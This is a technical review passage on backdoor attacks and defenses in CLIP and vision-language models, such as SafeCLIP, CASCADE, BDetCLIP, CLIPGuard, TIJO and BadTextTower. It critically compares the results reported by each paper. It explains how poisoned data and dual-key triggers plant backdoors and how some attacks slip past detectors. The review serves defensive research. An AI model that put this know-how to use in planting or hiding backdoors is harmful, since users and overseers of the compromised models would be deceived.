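1. It trains the image and text encoders separately for five passes. Similar images move together and so do similar captions, but no image is compared with a caption. A dog with a trigger ends up near other dogs, and its false caption near other captions about bananas.
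2. It makes one pass with the normal CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This is enough to connect dog photographs with dog captions in general, but too little to connect a few poisoned pairs.
3. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the cosine similarities of all the pairs and treats those with very high similarity as safe. The others are risky.
4. It trains on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss and uses the risky ones only to train each encoder separately. The safe set grows as training continues.

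In the first step, SafeCLIP also matches each image with its nearest neighbor in a changing pool of images. Without this matching, the triggered images could cluster because of the trigger they share.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison up to 0.15% of the data but cannot change the training procedure. They report that SafeCLIP lowered the attack success rate from as high as 100% to 0%. In their best case, about 4 in every million pairs in the safe set were poisoned.

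The method depends on a poisoned image and its caption belonging to different categories. In a clean-label attack the captions are true, so the poisoned pairs look safe. Huang and colleagues found that SafeCLIP's score detected such pairs with an AUROC of 0.4693 on ResNet-50 and 0.4424 on ViT-B/16, slightly worse than guessing. Their own detector reached 0.9706 on the same ResNet-50 model because it uses only the images.

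SafeCLIP also ranked some mismatched pairs poorly, with an AUROC of 0.5701 for a blended trigger on ResNet-50. The defense can still work despite a poor overall ranking if few of the pairs with the highest similarity are poisoned. This may be how it stopped BadCLIP++.

### A conformal test for captions

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second sign of poisoning, the similarity of the captions. Poisoned captions lie close together in embedding space because attackers tend to write them from a few templates that name the same target. The paper's detector, CASCADE, which appeared in August 2026, first looks for mismatched pairs and then for captions that resemble the ones in those pairs.

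For the first stage, CASCADE uses part of an image-captioning model to turn the image embedding I into the text embedding T̂ that a fitting caption might have. It compares this with the embedding T of the actual caption:

$$\Delta=\big|\cos(I,\hat T)-\cos(I,T)\big|.$$

A large Δ suggests a false caption. CASCADE accepts the pairs that very probably belong to the group with the smallest Δ values and puts the 100 pairs with the largest values in a reference set of presumed poison. It leaves the rest undecided.

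The second stage computes how far each undecided caption is from the reference captions, as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. Call this distance a, and let a_i be the distance of reference caption i from the other reference captions. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:a_i\ge a\}}{101}.$$

CASCADE treats a pair as poisoned unless p is small, for example below 0.05. If only three reference captions are at least as far from the others as the new caption is, p is 4/101, or 0.04, and CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. If 40 are, p is 0.41 and CASCADE rejects the pair.

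This test is guaranteed to pass at most 5% of poisoned pairs, provided they are exchangeable with the reference pairs, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The condition holds only approximately, because CASCADE chooses the reference pairs for their extreme mismatch. In eight of the nine attacks tested, between 92% and 98% of the reference pairs were actually poisoned. The paper gives no figure for the ninth attack, which used true captions and where one would expect the most mistakes. The guarantee also does not cover poisoned pairs that the first stage accepts, because they never reach the test.

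With 0.5% of Conceptual Captions poisoned, CASCADE had an AUROC of 0.9999 against seven attacks, 0.9453 against the attack with true captions, and 0.9358 against dual-embedding BadCLIP. BadCLIP's optimized patch moves the image toward the target caption, which reduces the mismatch between them. Training on the pairs CASCADE accepted reduced the average attack success rate from 80.37% without a defense to 0.12%, and kept clean accuracy within two points of training on clean data.

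With only the first stage, which looks for mismatched images and captions, the attack success rate was zero for seven attacks but 36.72% for the attack with true captions and 89.27% for BadCLIP. Adding the second stage lowered the last two rates to 0.84% and 0.26%. The published algorithm doesn't explain this improvement, because its second stage only adds pairs to those the first stage accepted.

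The comparison with other defenses is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues say they ran all of them in the same setting, with ResNet-50, but their AUROCs for DAO against patch, blended, warp and SIG triggers exactly match the results that Huang and colleagues got on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, DAO had scored above 0.996 against all four, so the claimed advantage over DAO may not exist.

Chen and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. All three made triggered images resemble the target, and two also made the captions more varied. AUROC fell to between 0.9385 and 0.9577. The defense still removed most of the attacks' effect, but ASR after the defense rose from an average of 0.12% in the main tests to between 8.49% and 11.03%.

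### Attention heads and MLP layers

A defender without the training data can examine how the model processes an image. Many CLIP image encoders are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads combine information from different parts of the image, and MLPs process the information at each position separately.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, break the image representation down into the contributions of these components. Leaving out smaller terms and the final scaling to length one, it has the form

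$$I(x)=\sum_{l,h}a_{l,h}(x)+\sum_l m_l(x),$$

where a_{l,h} comes from head h in layer l and m_l from the MLP in layer l. Comparing these terms for clean and triggered images shows where the trigger acts.

He and colleagues found that local patches mainly affect attention heads, especially in the last layer, while global perturbations mainly affect MLPs spread over several late layers. Even with a patch, some heads in the last layer keep their normal roles, such as representing color or location. They therefore propose identifying the affected heads and repairing their contributions while the model is in use, or rejecting images that affect too many heads.

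Repairing only the heads would leave the MLP terms unchanged. Suppose a dog photograph normally has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "dog" and 0.18 with "banana", and a trigger raises the "banana" similarity by 0.13. If heads contribute 0.11 of the increase and MLPs 0.02, repairing the heads lowers the "banana" similarity to 0.20, and the model predicts "dog". If heads contribute 0.02 and MLPs 0.11, the repair lowers it only to 0.29, and the model still predicts "banana" even if the "dog" similarity returns to 0.27.

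These numbers are invented, and "mainly" does not rule out a global trigger that affects enough heads for the filter to detect. But a defense that examines only heads has the same weakness as a search for a patch, even though it does not refer to the trigger's size.

### Contrasting prompts

In *BDetCLIP*, Niu, He and colleagues (2024) test incoming images without access to the model's internals. They observed that the embedding of a clean image matches a good description of a class noticeably better than it matches the class name followed by an irrelevant sentence. The gap is smaller for triggered images. They suggest this is because typical triggers are simple pixel patterns with no meaning, so the resulting embedding has little in common with the details in a description.

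BDetCLIP has a language model write several accurate descriptions of each class and one short, unrelated sentence. Let D_j be the average embedding of the descriptions of class j, and R_j the embedding of its name with the unrelated sentence. The score adds up the differences over all classes:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_j\big[\cos(I(x),D_j)-\cos(I(x),R_j)\big].$$

BDetCLIP flags an image if its score is below a threshold. It sums the score over all classes because the defender doesn't know which one is correct.

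Niu and colleagues tested BDetCLIP against patch and blended triggers with three ImageNet classes as targets, and its average AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.975. Using true captions in the training data did not help the attacker, with AUROCs from 0.931 to 0.993, because BDetCLIP does not use those captions. BDetCLIP checked 50,000 images in about three minutes, while TeCo, which tests how predictions change when it corrupts an image, took more than ten hours and was usually less accurate.

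Detection depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. When the maximum length of the irrelevant sentences rose from 10 words to 30, the AUROC for a blended trigger fell from 0.887 to 0.644.

Against dual-embedding BadCLIP, BDetCLIP's AUROC was 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794. This fits the proposed explanation, since BadCLIP's patch places an image close to real pictures of the target, and such an image may react to a change of text much as a real picture of a banana would. After a repair with CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time, but BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909, so a repair that leaves the attack working can still make triggered images easier to detect. Niu and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

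### Sensitive regions

CLIPGuard, from September 2026, tries to remove the trigger from the image instead of rejecting it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, assume that covering the trigger changes the embedding much more than covering other parts of the image. Their method needs only the embeddings and similarity scores:

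1. It divides the image into a grid, usually 8 by 8, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the embedding moves.
2. Within the most sensitive cells, it uses a segmentation model to outline separate objects or shapes.
3. It fills in each outlined region with plausible background and scores the result. The score rises with the change in the embedding and with the drop in similarity to the captions that had matched best.
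4. It keeps the filled-in version of every region whose score exceeds a threshold.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 model on a training set in which they had poisoned 10% of the images. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and 99.9%. The table shows the ASR with CLIPGuard.

| Trigger | STL-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.90% | 4.13% |
| Blended | 6.19% | 5.92% |
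| Physical object | 2.73% | 4.56% |
| Perturbation, true labels | 1.05% | 2.10% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 3.34% | 2.13% |
| Text written in the image | 4.98% | 3.14% |
| TrojVQA, from Walmer and colleagues | 2.16% | 4.19% |

For the first four triggers, average clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95% on STL-10 and from 58.26% to 54.69% on the ImageNet subset. The ImageNet figures are puzzling because the subset has only ten classes, and 58% is very low for a model of this kind. The best original CLIP model reached 76.2% on all 1,000 classes. The comparison with PAR also looks doubtful because the paper gives PAR's remaining ASR against BadCLIP as 30.40% on both datasets, the figure that Singh and colleagues had reported for ResNet-50.

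The blended result is the most interesting because a trigger spread over the whole image should not produce one especially sensitive region. Covering one of 64 cells would remove less than 2% of the trigger. Blended triggers left the highest ASR on both datasets, but it was still low, at about 6%. Perhaps filling in several regions disrupts the pattern enough, or some parts of the overlay matter much more than others. A warp or a faint optimized perturbation of the whole image would better test the assumption that triggers produce a sensitive region, but the tests included neither. They also included no adaptive attack.

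A concept trigger, as in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), might leave CLIPGuard no separate region to remove. CLIPGuard would also miss a trigger in the text, one of the ways to attack CLIP that *Beyond Native Success* (2026) describes.

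## Triggers split between image and text

The searches for hidden triggers described so far change only the image. An attacker can defeat such a search with a dual-key trigger, which activates the backdoor only when its image part and its text part are both present. Walmer and colleagues introduced dual-key backdoors in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a picture by choosing from a fixed list.

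### A backdoor with two keys

In the "wallet" example, the patch is a small square in the middle of the picture, and "consider" is the first word of the question. The table shows averages over eight models, using the most effective patch.

| Patch in the image | "Consider" in the question | How often the backdoor produces "wallet" |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | normal answers, about as accurate as a clean model's |
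| yes | no | under 0.3% |
| no | yes | 1.1% |
| yes | yes | 98.3% |

The backdoor activates only when both the image and text triggers are present. Its main advantage for the attacker is that users are unlikely to set it off by accident. A user might well begin a question with "consider", but the image would also have to contain something very similar to the patch.

Models do not learn this behavior easily. The VQA models in these tests first run the picture through an object detector, which outputs numerical features for the 36 regions most likely to contain objects. The detector may distort or drop the patch, while the trigger word reaches the model intact. With patches of a single color, the word alone produced "wallet" for almost 30% of questions. The patch in the table did better because Walmer and colleagues had optimized it to make the detector detect purple flowers.

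Newer image-reading chatbots also tend to rely on the text part of a trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on two such models, measured how often each part of a trigger works alone. In one attack, a word and a patch of noise make LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer. In another, a dual-key trigger modeled on Walmer and colleagues' makes Qwen2.5-VL answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. Each model was trained both with and without examples that pair only one part of the trigger with the normal answer. Walmer and colleagues had also used such examples.

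| Attack | One-part examples in training | Text part alone | Image part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | no | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 79.1% | 0% | 81.7% |
| Mona Lisa, Qwen2.5-VL | no | 94.9% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| Mona Lisa, Qwen2.5-VL | yes | 3.1% | 0.9% | 95.7% |

Only the last row shows a true dual-key backdoor. In the other three rows, the attacker supplied an image part and a text part, but the model learned a text trigger, which a search over the text alone might find. A high success rate with both parts present therefore doesn't prove that a test attack needs both.

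### Why a search over one input fails

If a defender runs trigger inversion on the image and leaves the questions unchanged, the model will answer "wallet" less than 0.3% of the time, even when the search tries the attacker's exact patch. If the model gives "wallet" an average probability of 0.3%, the loss is about −ln 0.003, or 5.8, which is too high to make the search stop there. A search over words has the same problem. The correct word alone gives a loss of about 4.5, while the correct word and patch together give about 0.02.

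Combining the results of both searches doesn't help either, because neither would detect its half of the trigger. An image search may still find another patch that produces "wallet", but clean models can have such patches too.

A split trigger works only when both parts are present, so a defense that removes triggers from inputs can stop the attack by removing either one. A filter that erases the image patch, for example, doesn't need to check the question.

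Checking whether an answer is suspiciously stable is much less effective. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP-ViTA, which extends STRIP by replacing some of the words as well as blending the image with others. Even when allowed to reject 10% of clean inputs, it accepted 65% to 77% of triggered ones. One likely reason is that the changes often destroy one part of the trigger, so the answer varies as it would for a clean input.

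### How TIJO searches both inputs

Sur and colleagues designed TIJO (Trigger Inversion using Joint Optimization) to defend against dual-key backdoors. The defender has a trained VQA model and a few clean examples and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

Write D(x) for the features that the detector extracts from picture x, q for a question, and f for the part of the model that combines them into an answer. For a candidate answer c, TIJO looks for a word w and a feature vector v that minimize

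$$\mathbb{E}_{x,q}\Big[\ell\big(f(w\,q,\;D(x)+v),\,c\big)\Big].$$

Here w q is the question with w placed in front, and D(x) + v means that the same vector v is added to the features of all 36 regions. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives answer c. The procedure is as follows:

1. TIJO starts with an arbitrary word and a random vector.
2. It computes how the average loss would change with small changes to the vector and to the word's embedding. It then adjusts the vector in the direction that lowers the loss.
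3. A word cannot change gradually, so TIJO estimates the effect of switching to each word in the vocabulary and takes the best one. If g is the gradient with respect to the current word's embedding e(w), the estimate for a new word w′ is (e(w′) − e(w)) · g.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 15 times.
5. It runs the whole search for every possible answer and records the lowest loss.
6. A simple classifier (logistic regression), trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, uses this lowest loss to judge the new model.

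For example, suppose embeddings have two entries and the gradient is (2, −1). Switching to "consider" would change the embedding by (−1, 1) and the loss by an estimated −3. Switching to "ladder" would change the embedding by (1, 0) and the loss by an estimated +2. TIJO therefore changes the word to "consider", which has the lower estimate.

Each round updates both the vector and the word, so progress on one can help the other. A vector that captures part of the patch's effect makes the correct word look like a better choice, and having the correct word then makes it worthwhile to improve the vector further.

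### Features instead of pixels

Adding the vector after the detector avoids two problems with the more natural approach of searching for a patch in the picture itself, as Neural Cleanse does. First, the detector passes on only its 36 best regions, and none of them may contain the patch being tried. Second, when Sur and colleagues forced the detector to include a region around the patch, the search still failed because a random starting patch affected the features too little to provide much of a gradient.

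The drawback is that TIJO doesn't show what the image trigger looks like. Sur and colleagues tried to turn the vectors back into image patches, which they pasted onto clean pictures, and they also supplied the recovered word if the backdoor needed one. For models with image-only backdoors, the vectors produced the target answer at least 91% of the time on average in every architecture, but the patches did so at most 6% of the time. For dual-key models, the vectors produced it 26% to 98% of the time, depending on the architecture, and the patches at most 27%.

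The recovered words are more informative. TIJO found the exact trigger word in 75.6% of dual-key models. Some of its errors were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder", while others were far off, such as "nasa" for "stool".

Adding the vector only to the detector's top region lowered the AUC for dual-key models from 0.92 to 0.72. The attacker's patch covers one small area, but a defender who restricted the search in the same way would have to guess which region carries the patch's effect.

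### Results on TrojVQA

Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 VQA models for testing defenses. It has 240 clean models, 240 with dual-key backdoors, and 360 whose trigger is only a patch or only a word. The models combine ten architectures with four object detectors.

The table gives the AUC, another name for the AUROC used earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with additional penalties. The last three columns show results for versions of TIJO.

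| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Text only | Image only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | – | – | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Single-color patch | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimized patch | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and single-color patch | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimized patch | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All dual-key models | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

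Neural Cleanse's score of 0.50 on dual-key models is weak evidence about split triggers, because it also did badly on patches alone. TABOR's results are stronger evidence, because it detected both kinds of patch almost perfectly but fell to chance when the backdoor also required a word. The score of TIJO's image-only version also fell, from at least 0.99 to 0.67.

The joint search also works for all the simpler triggers, which we couldn't have assumed in advance. A backdoor that needs only a word will respond to the correct word whatever vector accompanies it, so searching both inputs hurts detection little. The largest drop is on optimized patches, where the AUC is 0.95 instead of 0.99.

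TIJO's average of 0.92 combines different results for the two kinds of dual-key trigger. It scored 0.97 when the patch had a single color but 0.86 when the patch was optimized, and the second score varied a lot between test runs. Attacks with optimized patches also succeeded more often, at 91.8% on average compared with 77.2% for single-color patches, so an attacker would prefer the kind that TIJO detects less well.

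At its best threshold, the classifier correctly classified 85.6% of the models in the combined dual-key group and misjudged about one in seven, which the AUC doesn't show. The evaluation also tested each group of models separately, so it doesn't show how well one threshold would work for a defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect.

According to the paper's abstract, TIJO improved on the best single-input methods "from an AUC of 0.6 to 0.92". But the method that scored 0.6 looks for anomalies in the model's weights and doesn't search either input. The best earlier single-input method scored 0.50, so the improvement was larger than the abstract reports.

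It is less clear why the image-only version did better than chance on dual-key models. Its success came mostly from four of the ten architectures, which Sur and colleagues suggest are poorly suited to dual-key triggers. But Walmer and colleagues found that the largest of the four responded to the word alone less often than the smallest architecture in the collection, which suggests that it had learned the two-part trigger better.

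### What TIJO takes for granted

TIJO also has a restricted threat model. It assumes that the object detector is clean and that the attacker has tampered only with the part of the model that combines image and question. If the backdoor were in the detector, TIJO would be searching the wrong component.

The search also matches the form of the test triggers. It looks for one word at the start of the question, where Walmer and colleagues put theirs, so the results don't cover phrases or words elsewhere in the question. The search has to try every possible answer, which is feasible for a fixed list but not for a chatbot that writes free text.

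The classifier needs example models with known labels. The combined dual-key group had 320, but a defender with a single suspicious model may have none. Sur and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, and there is reason to think they could work against TIJO. GRASP, an attack by another research team, changes how a backdoored model responds near the trigger so that gradient-based searches miss it, though it wasn't aimed at TIJO.

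Some clean models also look backdoored. TIJO found a word and vector with a loss close to zero in several of them, especially in three of the ten architectures. Sur and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Judging models by how often the recovered trigger worked, instead of by the loss, gave an AUC of only 0.53, because the search could find working triggers in clean models too. This may be partly because the vector is unconstrained, so it can represent changes that no real picture could produce. We therefore can't tell whether someone could exploit these clean models with an actual patch.

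*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem much more widely. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that supported both the dual-key attack and TIJO. It describes clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and notes that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. A detector that flags a clean model may therefore have found a real weakness, even though nobody planted a backdoor.

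The report by Reese and colleagues repeats the 2023 figures for TIJO, so it adds no independent test. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, but write that it assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space. They also found that detectors easily overfit to the example models used to train them, and that techniques developed for one domain often fail in another. Both findings are reasons for caution about a classifier trained on TrojVQA, where all the dual-key triggers follow one design.

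### From VQA models to CLIP

The VQA models combine image and question inside one network, so the network can learn to react only when both parts of a trigger are present. CLIP encodes image and text separately, so the patch affects only the image embedding and the word affects only the text embedding, each independently of the other input. CLIP combines the two embeddings only when it computes their cosine similarity.

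This is still enough for a dual-key backdoor, at least in principle. Let s be the cosine between a photograph and a caption that doesn't fit it, and let u be a direction at right angles to both embeddings. Suppose that the patch gives the image embedding a component a along u, and the word gives the text embedding a component b along u. After rescaling to length one, the cosine with both parts present is

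$$s\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}+ab.$$

The term ab appears only if both parts are there. With s = 0.18 and a = b = 0.5, the cosines are:

| Patch | Word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.18 |
| yes | no | 0.16 |
| no | yes | 0.16 |
| yes | yes | 0.39 |

In the earlier example, a photograph of a dog had a cosine of 0.27 with its correct caption, so 0.39 would be a very strong false match. A defender who compares patched images only with ordinary captions, as InverTune (the defense by Sun and colleagues) does, would see a slight drop in cosine and nothing suspicious.

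Unlike the answers of a VQA model, CLIP's image embeddings could let a defender find the patch without knowing the word. The patch pushes every image embedding toward u even when the word is absent, so the defender could search for a change that moves all images in the same direction. The size of the shift alone, however, might not reveal the patch. In the example, the squared distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its patched copy is 0.27, less than the 0.4 that Bansal and colleagues measured for noise in a clean model.

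A joint search like TIJO's should also be possible in CLIP, with the word passing through the text encoder and the image change through the image encoder. The search could probably work directly on pixels, because CLIP has no detector that discards most of the picture. But TIJO's assumption that the vision component is clean does not hold for most of the attacks on CLIP described above, which put the backdoor in the image encoder.

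Chatbots such as LLaVA are closer to the VQA models because they feed the output of a CLIP-style image encoder into a language model, which processes it together with the question. They have no fixed list of answers, so a defender could try looking for the target text instead of the trigger. BAIT, another TrojAI method that Reese and colleagues describe, does this for text-only language models. In a backdoored model, each word of the target text makes the next unusually likely. BAIT therefore starts replies to ordinary prompts with each word in the vocabulary and checks whether the model continues with near certainty.

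BAIT doesn't need to find the trigger, so it matters little whether the trigger has one part or two. Its tests included backdoors that needed one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for trigger and target together. But the targets in these tests were mostly sentences of 5 to 20 words. A one-word target such as "wallet" has no later words to predict, and CLIP alone generates no text.

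## Backdoors in the text encoder and the uses that expose them

A dual-key trigger needs a word in the text as well as a change to the image, but a word can also activate a backdoor on its own. Whether such a word does harm depends on how a system uses CLIP. A trained CLIP model can be used in three ways, and different triggers work in each.

| What the system reads | Typical use | Where a trigger can be |
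|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings only | A classifier trained on the embeddings | Image |
| Text embeddings only | Storing or comparing prompts and search queries | Text |
| The score between image and text | Zero-shot classification, image search, choosing the best of several pictures | Image, text or both |

Systems that use the score also differ in which inputs outsiders can supply. In zero-shot classification, the developer usually writes the captions and outsiders provide the images, so the trigger will normally be in an image. In image search, users type the query, so an attacker can put a trigger in the text.

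### One model, several uses

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, June 2026) audits how much a backdoor's effect depends on how the model is used, with a method called Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE). The researchers reproduced five attacks on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model that started from OpenAI's weights, then kept each backdoored model fixed and changed only its use. Most tests used CIFAR-10, normally with "airplane" as the target.

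The five attacks are BadEncoder, dual-embedding BadCLIP, the poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis, prompt BadCLIP, and ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions. The table shows how often each attack produced its target.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
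| Carlini and Terzis | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Prompt BadCLIP | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | not applicable | 0.09% |

Xiang and colleagues seem to have counted the target class's own images, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the two figures near 10% don't indicate a partly successful attack.

"Not applicable" means that the trigger cannot enter through that use or that the target has no meaning there. DIFE keeps these cases separate from zeros because a zero would suggest that the model had passed a test. For example, a classifier that takes only image embeddings as input never receives a text trigger.

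The audit covers one architecture. Xiang and colleagues repeated the main classification tests with three random seeds, but most other results come from a single run. None of the seven uses they define relies on text embeddings alone.

### Swapping the encoders

To find out which encoder carries a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues paired encoders from a clean model with encoders from a backdoored one. If the attack works whenever the backdoored model's image encoder is present, that encoder carries the backdoor. The table gives the results as fractions, and chance is about 0.10 in the first three rows.

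| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

The ToxicTextCLIP row appears to use a retrieval measure, for which the clean model scores about 0.001.

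Write a₀₀ for the result with two clean encoders, a₁₀ for the result with only the image encoder poisoned, and a₁₁ for the result with both poisoned. The share of the attack's effect that the image encoder produces alone is

$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}.$$

For dual-embedding BadCLIP, the image encoder's share of the total effect is 0.9001/0.9002, or 0.9999, and the text encoder's share is 0.0002. Xiang and colleagues name an encoder as the carrier only if its share is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 larger than the next largest share, and the total effect is at least 0.05. ToxicTextCLIP's total effect was 0.0004, and in the wrong direction, so they found no stable carrier for it.

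The least obvious result is for dual-embedding BadCLIP, whose backdoor is entirely in the image encoder even though the attack optimizes its patch against both image and text embeddings. The backdoor that Carlini and Terzis planted using false captions is also in the image encoder. The method used to plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to which encoder will contain it.

### Prompt BadCLIP

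Swapping encoders cannot locate the backdoor in prompt BadCLIP (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), because the attack leaves both encoders unchanged. The backdoor is in a small added network that generates part of each class prompt from the image embedding, so a trigger in the image also changes the text embeddings.

Across 11 datasets, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on the classes used in training and 99.0% on other classes from the same datasets. When Bai and colleagues instead used learned prompts that stay the same for every image, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on the training classes but only 2.2% on the others, so the network lets the backdoor carry over to new classes.

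Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of this attack separately.

| Backdoored prompts | Trigger in the image | How often the model chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.0000 |
| yes | no | 0.1002 |
| no | yes | 0.0998 |
| no | no | 0.1019 |

The attack needs both parts, but this is not a dual-key trigger, because the prompts are part of the model and only the image contains a trigger. The second row therefore shows the backdoored model behaving normally on clean images. The third row is more useful because it shows that this trigger does not threaten someone who takes the two encoders and writes ordinary prompts.

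That finding is hard to reconcile with the audit's 100% attack success for a classifier on image embeddings. If the image encoder is clean, its embeddings can't pass a backdoor to the classifier. The paper also reports 100% success and the same clean accuracy for the attack's original test, which it lists as "downstream classification" and which uses the prompts and trigger together. The audit's figure probably comes from that test rather than from reusing the image embeddings alone.

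### Poisoned captions

ToxicTextCLIP's weak results in the audit should be compared with the original attack. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a small number of them poisoned. The images were ordinary photographs, and the trigger, either a rare word or an innocent-looking sentence, appeared only in the captions.

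They then searched a set of COCO photographs using captions as queries. Adding the trigger to a query was meant to return photographs of boats. A boat ranked first for 92.66% of queries with the trigger word and 98.68% with the trigger sentence, compared with 0.38% in a model that had not been attacked.

Yao and colleagues also tested three defenses. The table shows how often a boat still came first.

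| Trigger | No defense | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 92.66% | 48.21% | 90.66% | 29.72% |
| Sentence | 98.68% | 91.15% | 86.63% | 60.96% |

SafeCLIP removed about two thirds of the word trigger's effect, so the abstract's description of the attack as bypassing all three defenses is too strong for that trigger. SafeCLIP looks for captions that don't match their images, and the poisoned captions described something other than boats.

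CleanCLIP's failure is more worrying because CleanCLIP does train the text encoder, using captions with some words swapped or deleted. These edits probably leave the trigger in place most of the time. If so, CleanCLIP has the same weakness here as with striped patches.

The version in the audit was far less successful, placing a target image among the top five results for only 7.5% of triggered queries, compared with 98.87% for the word trigger in the original. Xiang and colleagues tried eight settings, and the best reached 21.5%. In a separate test, where CLIP reordered a fixed list of candidates, adding the trigger made the target slightly less likely to come first, even with the best setting. Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's already trained model, whereas Yao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, which may explain much of the difference.

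Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions does not give an attacker control of the text encoder. Their results support this only for their own reproduction, which hardly worked. In the original search test, only the query changed, so the trigger could affect the ranking of the photographs only through the text encoder. If that test's results are right, poisoned captions can plant a backdoor in the text encoder.

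### BadTextTower

The audit also introduces an attack, BadTextTower, in which a dishonest provider changes the text encoder, but not the image encoder, before releasing the model. The trigger is a meaningless word placed before a text about cars, and the target is "airplane".

The main result is a "query hijack rate" of 99.1%, which is a percentage of images, not queries. Xiang and colleagues compared photographs of airplanes with the ten class captions, after adding the trigger word to only the automobile caption. That caption was the best match for 99.1% of the photographs.

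This figure alone doesn't prove that the text encoder carries the backdoor. A control version in which only the image encoder was trained also scored 99.1%, perhaps because training had moved airplane photographs toward the triggered caption. The swap test is better evidence, because the rate was 99.1% with the poisoned text encoder, whichever image encoder was present, and 0.1% with the clean text encoder.

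A classifier that used only BadTextTower's image embeddings chose the target 0.17% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean inputs was 98.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

Three more tests are closer to real uses. In each, the candidate images stayed the same and CLIP had to rank them or choose one.

| Use | Candidates | Rise in how often an airplane came first |
|---|---|---|
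| Searching COCO photographs | 5,000, including 250 airplanes | 52.5 points |
| Reordering a short list | 10, including 1 airplane | 89.0 points |
| Choosing a computer-generated picture | 6, including 1 airplane | 75.2 points |

In the COCO search, the share of queries with an airplane among the top five results rose from 0% to 100%. In one example, the highest-ranked airplane moved from 886th place to first. In the last test, the clean model chose the airplane in 24.8% of 500 groups, while BadTextTower chose it in all of them. The image generator was clean.

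An attacker still has to get the trigger word into the query, and the collection has to contain a target image. Xiang and colleagues varied the trigger word and the class it was attached to but always used "airplane" as the target, so their results may depend on that choice.

### The apparent conflict over retrieval

In the audit, dual-embedding BadCLIP and BadEncoder each had a success rate of 0.01% in retrieval, which seems to contradict earlier work. On the same ViT-B/32 architecture, Singh and colleagues measured a retrieval success rate of 96.8% for dual-embedding BadCLIP, and Wang and colleagues measured 100% for both attacks.

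The difference is where the trigger was. Singh and colleagues put it in an image and asked the model to find matching captions. The attacks Wang and colleagues tested also use image triggers. In the audit's COCO search, the trigger was a word in the query and the photographs were unaltered. No word triggers BadEncoder or dual-embedding BadCLIP, so their results in that search did not change at all.

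The 0.01% comes from the audit's main set of tests, which the paper describes less clearly. It says the trigger in the retrieval test can be in either the image or the text, but not which was used. Zero-shot classification is itself a search for the best caption in a short list, so a model that picks "airplane" for 99.98% of triggered images should not almost always miss it when the same images are used to search for captions. The test therefore almost certainly used text queries and clean images. If so, under DIFE's rules, the entries for these image-triggered attacks should be "not applicable".

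Prompt BadCLIP fits this explanation. Bai and colleagues reported a 98.3% success rate in retrieval using triggered images as queries with the backdoored prompts in place. The success rate was 0.10% in the audit's standard retrieval test, which did not keep the prompts.

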